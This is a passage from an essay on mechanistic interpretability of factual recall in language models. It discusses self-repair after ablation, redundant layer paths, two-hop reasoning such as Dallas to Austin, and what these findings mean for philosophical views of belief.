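They found repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head than with it.

Part of this repair has nothing to do with backup components. Before a transformer scores its final vector, it divides the vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, then

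change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the right token has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first two values are invented. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. The rescaling also enlarges the scores of rival tokens, so it isn't a second way to recall the fact. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average, but they regard this as a rough figure.

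Some of the remaining repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, a single neuron often made up for a tenth of what the head had contributed. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

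Cancellation also occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's update. The average cosine similarity between adjacent updates was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means right angles. If two updates have the same length, this means the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The correction depended causally on the previous layer's update, growing or shrinking roughly in proportion to it.

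One layer may write something that the next partly removes, which complicates the idea that facts simply accumulate in the residual stream. Removing a layer can therefore do less harm than expected, even when no other layer can replace it, because the later layer's correction disappears along with the update. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the early tracing results in GPT-2 XL.

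### Why removal understates what a part does

When a model compensates for damage, the effect of removing a part is a poor measure of what the part normally does. Suppose that part A contributes 1.0 to an answer and the rest of the model makes up for 70% of its loss, while part B contributes 0.5 and nothing makes up for its loss. Removing A lowers the total by 0.3, and removing B lowers it by 0.5. An experimenter who ranks the parts by these effects will put B first, although A normally contributes twice as much.

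When a model can recall a fact by two complete routes, removing either one doesn't stop the model from recalling it, so someone who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The same problem made it hard to tell which of Inspector Clouseau's beliefs led to his conclusion. The experimenter has to remove both routes together, and must first know which two to remove. A model with 32 layers has over four billion combinations of layers, so testing all of them is impractical.

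Rushing and Nanda think the problem is often manageable, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. This helps with listing the important components, but less with erasing a fact, because a route the experimenter overlooked may keep the fact available. The experiments in *Summing Up the Facts* avoid the problem by removing only what a component adds directly to the final score. Later components still receive the same input from it, so they have no damage to respond to.

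Removing part of a model, like adding noise in causal tracing, can put the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. Rushing and Nanda suspect that much of what looks like repair may be an accidental result of this.

### Different sequences of layers

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy at the subject's name, where most of the lookup seems to happen. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly with a single token. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of layers that is enough to process the name.

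The search begins by freezing the name's vectors from a certain layer onward, an operation called "lock". Locking Angela Merkel's vectors too early makes the model give a useless answer such as "The". In the published example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German".

The model may not need every layer up to that point. Hochman and colleagues tested this with a second operation, isolate, using vectors from the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". They fed Merkel's starting vectors directly into a later layer and gave Gates's vectors to the layers they had skipped. When they jumped to layer 5, the model answered "English", so the jump had skipped something necessary. When they jumped to layer 4, it answered "German". They therefore kept layer 4 and tried the longest possible jump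 from its output, to layer 8. The search stops once the model can answer correctly without processing the name any further.

This test is demanding because later words can read from the name at every layer. Gates's vectors therefore give them information about the wrong person at every layer the path skips, and the model has to answer "German" despite this.

Hochman and colleagues call the resulting sequence a minimal computation path. To look for alternatives, they ran the search again without requiring the path to end by the layer that lock had identified. This produced a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen:

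| Average over prompts | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Length, counting the starting vector as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Paths that must also pass information to later words | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

They also joined the beginning of a prompt's primary path to the end of its alternative path. At least one such hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen.

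The last row of the table suggests that a path isn't always just a sequence of steps at the name. In half of Llama's primary paths, later words had to read from the name at some intermediate layer, before the model had finished processing it. In a related test, Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers the finished vector but replaced everything before it with Gates's vectors. Llama then failed on 44.5% of its primary paths and 76.6% of its alternative ones. For these prompts, the finished vector doesn't contain everything the model needs, and some of the recall may happen at the later words.

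### How well the claims hold up

The study's title calls factual retrieval redundant, distributed and non-contiguous. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen well, since 78.6% of its primary paths skip at least one layer, but only 33.1% of Llama's do. The averages imply that a primary path in Llama uses about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers available to it, counting from layer 0. So for most facts, Llama needs an unbroken run of layers from the start of the network, which is roughly what one would expect from the three-stage account.

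The evidence that a fact is spread over the weights of several layers is weaker than it looks. Hochman and colleagues infer this because several layers have to process the name. But they also say that a layer on a path may be extracting the attribute from the weights, preparing the name's vector for extraction, or converting the result into a usable form. In Merkel's case, early layers might combine the tokens of her name, one layer might supply "German", and another might make it readable. All of these layers would be on the path, although only one stored the fact.

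The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because their smallest unit is a whole layer, including its attention heads and MLP neurons. Two facts can have identical paths and still depend on different neurons, or on different directions across the same neurons. The lookup of one fact might also be spread over thousands of neurons in a single layer.

"Redundant" is the best-supported description, but the percentages need careful interpretation. An alternative path counts as different even if it shares most of its layers with the primary path. The published layer counts show that alternatives use deeper layers on the whole, but not how many pairs of paths have no layers in common. A path also counts as successful whenever the right token ranks first, even by a small margin, so an alternative may support the answer much less strongly than the normal computation does.

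The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the search, which greedily takes the longest jump that works at each step and so favours late layers once it no longer has to finish early. In another experiment that supports this reading, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the most recent vectors from Merkel's own path instead of Gates's vectors. Path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended later, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The alternative route thus depends on how the experimenter bypasses the other layers, which would be odd if it led to a second copy of the fact at a fixed place.

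A greedy search can also miss paths, so Hochman and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on redundancy. The experiments show that later layers can process the name well enough to produce the answer. However, Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model ever uses these alternative routes when nobody intervenes, and that the routes could be "degenerate remnants of the training process".

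To find out, one could lock the name's vectors at the end of the primary path and measure the probability of "German", not just check that it still ranks first. If the probability stayed the same, later processing of the name would add nothing in ordinary runs. If it fell, say from 0.9 to 0.6, the later layers would normally contribute to the answer, even though the model can still produce it without them.

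### Separate copies or shared machinery

Suppose a model stored Merkel's mother tongue twice, once in layer 4 and once in layer 15. An editor would have to remove both entries to erase the fact, but each entry could still be a separate state, just as a file with a backup is still a separate file. Finding two separate states for a fact would contradict Ramsey, Stich and Garon at least as strongly as finding one, so redundancy alone does not support their view.

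Their argument would be somewhat stronger if the routes were different ways through machinery that all facts share. The hybrid paths may seem to show that they are, because in about a third of cases the second half of one route could use what the first half of the other produced. This could not happen if the routes were separate and each had its own intermediate code. Hochman and colleagues also note that the layers of the two paths don't always correspond one to one, so a single layer in one path may do the work of several in the other.

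But hybrids can work even if the model stores separate copies of the fact. For example, the primary path might identify Merkel in its early layers and then find "German" in layer 4, while the alternative path identifies her by other steps and finds a second copy in layer 15. If both ways of identifying her produce a similar vector, the early layers of the primary path can also lead to the copy in layer 15, and the hybrid works. Working hybrids are therefore evidence against fully self-contained routes, but only weak evidence against duplicate storage. The failure of hybrids for the other two thirds of prompts is equally weak evidence for duplicates, since two routes to one stored fact could also have incompatible intermediate steps.

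If all routes passed through a stage that identifies the person, they might share that stage's machinery. Hochman and colleagues looked for such a stage by copying vectors from each path into another prompt and checking whether the model could reproduce the person's full name. This worked for at least one point along 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, and less often on alternative paths. They conclude that a model can recall a fact without first forming an explicit representation of whom it is about. A more cautious conclusion is that any such representation is usually in a form this test can't decode.

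Two routes to the same answer may also use different facts. A model could get "German" from a stored association between Merkel and her mother tongue, or it could infer the answer from her nationality or the sound of her name. The path search treats all of these as recall of one fact because it checks only the final token. If the routes use different facts, removing one fact should disable the route that depends on it and leave the others working. That would be some evidence that the facts are separate, even if the model still answered "German".

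The components a model uses to recall a fact can also change during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed OLMo-7B through training and classified its attention heads by the kinds of tokens they help to produce. The heads specific to the answers of individual facts changed the most. Their overlap between the last intermediate version examined and the finished model was only 0.2, meaning two sets of 100 such heads would share about 33. That version had been trained on less than a third of the text, so the comparison spans more than two thirds of training. The MLP layers were more stable. This fits the other evidence that models are more flexible in how they extract a fact than in where they look it up, though it doesn't show that the changing heads had stored anything.

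### What several routes mean for the three views

Localists can accept most of these results if they place facts in a region instead of a single layer, because the layers needed at the name usually come early in both models. The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that deleting one entry would erase a fact, because the model may still be able to produce the answer from later layers. Hochman and colleagues, among others, suggest that edits outside the traced layers succeed by changing a step that the computation needs. The results weaken this suggestion too, because a model with alternative paths may have few such steps.

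Ramsey, Stich and Garon's case depends on whether the routes to one fact can be separated from the routes to others. None of these experiments tested that. When Hochman and colleagues bypassed a layer for Merkel's mother tongue, they didn't test whether the same change would disrupt her birthplace or another politician's mother tongue. Using the same layers for thousands of facts would be expected whether the facts were inseparable or each had its own direction within those layers.

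The third view, that facts can be separate while sharing weights, is compatible with several routes through shared layers. But for a fact with several routes to count as separate, there must be a set of directions, possibly in several layers, that an experimenter can remove together to suppress "German" along every route without damaging other facts. Finding one direction whose removal suppresses it along a single route is not enough. The more routes there are, the larger this set may be and the more likely it is to overlap with something else.

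The experiment with invented facts that would test tracing could also show whether the path search detects duplicate storage. The researcher would train one group of facts into an early MLP layer only, and a second group into an early layer and a late layer separately, so that either layer could supply the answer alone. If the search found alternative paths equally often for both groups, such paths would not be evidence of a second copy. If it found many more for the second group, the 80% figures for real facts would be much more informative about duplicate storage.

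The researcher could then try to remove a real fact, Merkel's mother tongue, by making small changes to the weights in the layers on her primary path. If the alternative path still produced "German", the model would have a separate source for the answer there. If both paths failed, they would depend on something in common. In either case, the researcher should check other facts only after removing every route to "German". If those facts are intact, redundancy has only made this one harder to remove. The 1990 argument would have the kind of support that existing experiments don't provide if every attempt to remove the last route also destroyed unrelated facts, and if this held for many facts and many methods of removal.

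## Whether one stored fact can be active while another is idle

Removing a model's knowledge of Merkel's mother tongue while leaving its knowledge of her birthplace intact would show that the model can lose one fact alone. Ramsey, Stich and Garon also required that a fact can be active on one occasion and idle on another, and that systems storing the same fact share something besides their answers. Experiments on location and editing provide little evidence about these two requirements. Questions that need two facts are more useful because the model must use a fact for something besides outputting it.

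### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a case of this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

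Because single neurons are often hard to interpret, the researchers trained a substitute for Haiku's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Few of its 30 million artificial neurons, called features, are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. For the Dallas prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the other features and the final answer, and mapped the results in an attribution graph. They then sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with the capital features to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

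They tested this by intervening in Haiku itself. When they pushed the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

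The graph also contained direct positive links from the Dallas features to "Austin", so Haiku seems to use both the two-step path and a shortcut. In a joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same combination in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They add that such graphs trace one run at a time and can't directly show how models store facts in general.

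The most important limit is that the graph describes the substitute, not the original model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that the transcoder is trained to approximate the original MLP layers and does so imperfectly. Correction terms account for the error, but nobody can interpret them. The graph also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why attention moved one piece of information and not another. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are among those successes. The Sacramento result is fairly safe from these doubts because it is a change in the original model's output. The evidence for the shortcut is less secure because it comes from the graphs.

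### Comparison with Clouseau

Clouseau could conclude that the butler was lying from the closed hotel alone or from the cancelled train alone. The two steps to "Austin" are different, because the model needs both the fact that Dallas is in Texas and the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The shortcut is more like Clouseau's case, because it could lead to "Austin" without either fact. If the graph is right, the shortcut and the two steps both contributed. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train could both have contributed too.

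The swap gives a better example of an idle fact. Haiku must store something that links California to Sacramento, since the Dallas prompt mentions neither. This link had no visible effect on the answer in the ordinary run, but it determined the answer once the California features were active. The stored fact about one state's capital can therefore be active while the fact about another's is idle, even if the model uses the same layers for both.

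However, the experiment shows whether "Texas" or "California" is active, not which stored fact made it active. The Texas features might become active because the model stores that Dallas is in Texas, or only because "Dallas" and "Texas" often occur together. The swap can't distinguish these explanations, because it inserts California without using any fact about where Dallas is. It also doesn't show that the weights behind "Sacramento" were idle in the ordinary run. In the two-weight memory, a key that overlapped with two stored items drew on both. Similarly, the weights that link California to Sacramento might affect the score of "Austin" even when no California feature is active.

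The Texas features plausibly represent something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a thing: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The features seem to meet all four, at least for questions like this one. But they represent Texas, which is not enough to represent the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Yetman also leaves open whether such states amount to beliefs.

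### From active content to a stored link

The 1990 reply that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs also applies to the Texas features. The mechanism that turns "Dallas" into "Texas" is a better candidate for the stored fact, because it remains in the weights between runs.

Suppose one neuron responds to Dallas and a neuron in a later layer responds to Texas. Let a be the activity of the Dallas neuron, u the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream when its activity is 1, and k the incoming weights of the Texas neuron. If we ignore the layers in between, the Dallas neuron's contribution to the input of the Texas neuron is

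contribution = a × (u · k)

The overlap u · k depends only on the weights, so it exists even when the model isn't running. The activity a changes from prompt to prompt. If u · k is 1.5 and a is 2 when the prompt mentions Dallas, the contribution is 3. If the prompt mentions Oakland instead, a is 0 and the contribution is 0, though u · k is still 1.5. On this picture, the fact stays stored in the weights, and a determines whether it is active on a given prompt.

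In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same quantity to study how GPT-J and Qwen3-8B handle questions with an unstated intermediate subject. They found that neurons for the intermediate subject activate later neurons, which supply the answer. Their editing method changes the layers of both kinds of neuron. When edited models had to use a new fact in a multi-step question, this method beat the best earlier one by 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B. Leaving out the layers for the intermediate subject lowered performance by 16.51%, so these links seem to matter for whether a model can use a fact. *Circuit Insights* similarly divides the influence of one transcoder feature on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not.

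In a transcoder, though, the fixed part belongs to the substitute, so a strong link between its Dallas and Texas features need not match any particular set of weights in the original model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the two neurons in the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

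The two neurons in the Dallas group were less specific. According to their automatically generated descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A link from either neuron to "Texas" can't by itself be the stored fact that Dallas is in Texas, because the model would use the same link for Houston. The fact might correspond to a direction across several such neurons, but this experiment didn't test that.

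A link specific to one fact would sometimes be active even when the question is about something else. Some attention heads extract much the same facts about a subject whatever the question, so several facts are often active together at first. They may still be separable, because a fact can be active at first without determining the answer. Experimenters therefore have to measure what a fact contributes to the answer, as well as whether its content appears in the model.

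Linking active content to weights therefore answers the 1990 reply in principle. To answer it for a real fact, someone would have to find the link, show that weakening the link removes only that fact, and show that the link contributes nothing to answers for which the fact is idle.

### How often models use the intermediate fact

The Dallas prompt is a single example, and models vary a good deal in whether they take the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested two-step tasks, including arithmetic, translation and factual questions such as the birth year of a film's director. They selected cases where Llama 3 3B answered both the separate steps and the combined question correctly. They read the residual stream at each layer as if that layer were the last, and recorded the best rank the intermediate answer reached at any layer.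 The score is 1 divided by this rank, so it is 1 if the director's name ranks first at some layer and 0.1 if its best rank is tenth.

In 82% of cases, the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer was usually either easy to find or practically absent. The English opposite nearly always appeared first when the model had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, but the director almost never appeared when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. Whether the intermediate answer appeared was mostly unrelated to accuracy. The intermediate answer appeared less often in tasks where one simple transformation, fitted to a hundred examples, could predict the answer's vector from the question's starting vector.

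The film case may be an example of idle facts. The model can name the director of *Cape Fear* and give Martin Scorsese's birth year, but it may reach 1942 without using either fact. The director could be present in a form the method can't detect, which weakens the evidence. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading the vectors and with interventions, so it is less likely that the method missed the director.

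Models also often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. Across four tasks, Llama 3 models that could answer both steps of a question failed on the combined question 72% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 39% at 405 billion. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions that span languages, again counting only cases where the model could answer both parts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name an invented person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of these people they usually failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model may retrieve the intermediate answer correctly and then not use it in its higher layers.

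So a model can store a fact, and even retrieve it, without the fact affecting an answer it is relevant to. People may be like this too. Friedman and Duede mention theories on which belief is fragmented, so that different contexts draw out different beliefs. But both of Clouseau's beliefs were available to him, so a fact that a model can't use in an inference is poor evidence that facts are separate in the way his case requires.

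Better evidence comes from experiments in which the answer changes along with the intermediate content. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) wrote new facts into three models and then tested them on two-step questions that depended on those facts. For each question, it checked whether the internal vector for the intermediate subject was closer to the new subject or the old one. Across three ways of writing the facts, the models answered 36% to 45% of questions correctly when the vector was closer to the new subject in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% otherwise. This is a correlation, so some other factor could have made both the vector match and the correct answer more likely on some questions.

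*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes a more direct test on models trained for multi-step questions. The experimenters isolated the effect of one intermediate answer by patching vectors between pairs of questions that differed in that answer but matched in all the other intermediate answers. The results indicate that these models look up the intermediate answers one after another in successive layers. Models with ordinary training may do so less consistently.

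Patching can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions like one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" but which requires the model to identify Simba first. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons at the end of the prompt and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked for the film's main character. In most cases the model then preferred the intermediate name:

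| Model | Questions tested | Answer shifted to the intermediate name | Of these, two non-overlapping sets of neurons each sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Changing twelve random neurons never had this effect. But the new activations came from a prompt whose answer is "Simba", so they may simply make the model output "Simba". They don't show that the model had used Simba as an intermediate step to reach "Scar". Activations from unrelated questions also typically removed 85% to 92% of the right answer's lead, though this varied widely, so part of the effect is just disruption. And where different sets of neurons can each produce the effect, no single set can be identified with the intermediate fact.

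In a separate test on capital cities, switching off 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B cut the right answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons' activity was nearly constant, so they apparently carried no information about the particular city, even though the answer depended on them. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 3.2% when they disabled 27 neurons, but such a result doesn't establish whether the neurons held any specific content. The capital-city experiments were small and run by one researcher, but others could easily adopt the control of swapping in values from other questions.

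### Shared concepts and shared facts

Ramsey and colleagues also claimed that networks that store the same fact have nothing in common that a science could describe. The best evidence against this comes from a study of concepts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they assigned to the multilingual parts of the computation, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 mattered enough to remain in all three simplified graphs. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language it was asked. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" worked the same way.

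One could call "the opposite of small is large" a fact, since it has the form of a triple. The researchers found shared features for the concept and for the operation, but they didn't observe the link between them, which would be the fact. The step from the "opposite" features to "large" seems to work by changing attention patterns, which the method can't detect. The entity cells that respond to a name in several scripts likewise represent a person or place rather than a fact.

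Comparisons between models have the same limit. Arora and colleagues sorted their 23 neurons in Llama into six groups that match the ones found in Haiku, despite the difference in model and method. The match is partly due to selection, because they chose the neurons by hand from a larger set and knew which groups to look for. Steering five of the six groups changed Llama's top answer, which supports the groups' labels. Both models therefore appear to break the question into similar steps. These similarities don't establish that both models store the same fact, because a model could have features for Dallas, Texas and naming capitals and still have learned that Dallas is in Oklahoma.

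An older result comes closer to describing the link. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues found that for certain relations a linear transformation closely approximates several layers of a model's computation, as Khandelwal and Pavlick recall. In symbols,

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the vector for the subject, o is the vector for the object, and the matrix W and the vector b are the same for all subjects of that relation. One pair of W and b would take Texas to Austin and California to Sacramento. Two models could have entirely different numbers in W and still both fit this description.

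The description counts as shared structure only if it captures more than the fact that both models output "Austin". It does if W and b, fitted only to other states, also give the right result for Texas, because this shows that the model handles all the capitals in the same way. But the models then share a way of handling the relation. Changing W would change the result for every state at once, so whatever is specific to Texas must be in its vector s. A model that had never learned the capital of Texas could have an equally good W for the other states. The approximation also holds only for certain relations, so it can't be a general account of what it means to store a fact.

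### A test for idle facts

Localists can point to identifiable features and neurons for the intermediate content in two-step recall, but these are involved in many facts. No experiment has found where the fact that Dallas is in Texas is stored. The 1990 argument is weaker than it was, because experimenters can now tell, at least in favourable cases, which of several possible intermediate answers affected a response. It remains unanswered where the claim is about weights, since nobody has shown that the weights for one fact contribute nothing while another fact is in use. The view that facts can be separate while sharing weights explains the swap from Texas to California most naturally, but it requires a stored link that experimenters can isolate, and so far they have isolated only the content at either end of the link.

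A proper test would reproduce Clouseau's case. Researchers could train a model on facts about invented people, including that Ana lives in Porto and works in Braga, without ever mentioning her country. Asked which country she is based in, the model could infer "Portugal" from either fact. The researchers would look for two small changes to the weights, one that removes only the fact about her home and one that removes only the fact about her office. They would then apply one change at a time, while holding the activity on the route from the other fact to the answer at its value from the original run.

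This is the repaired version of Clark's counterfactual test. Researchers can hold the office route at whatever activity it had, so they don't need to know beforehand which fact was idle. If removing the home fact lowered the probability of "Portugal" and removing the office fact did not, the home fact was active and the office fact was idle, even if the model could have used the office fact instead. Other prompts, such as one that asks for the country she commutes to, should reverse the result. If every change that removed one fact lowered the answer's probability by a similar amount whichever fact the question called for, the two facts would be inseparable in Ramsey and colleagues' sense.

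The same invented facts could be used to test for shared structure, with controls that the comparison between Network A and Network B lacked. Researchers would train many models from different random starting points. They would leave Ana's home out of the training data for half of the models, but mention Ana and Porto equally often in all of the data. They would then look for a measurable difference between the models that know the fact and those that don't, such as the strength of the link from "Ana" to "Porto", and check whether it also identifies which newly trained models know the fact.
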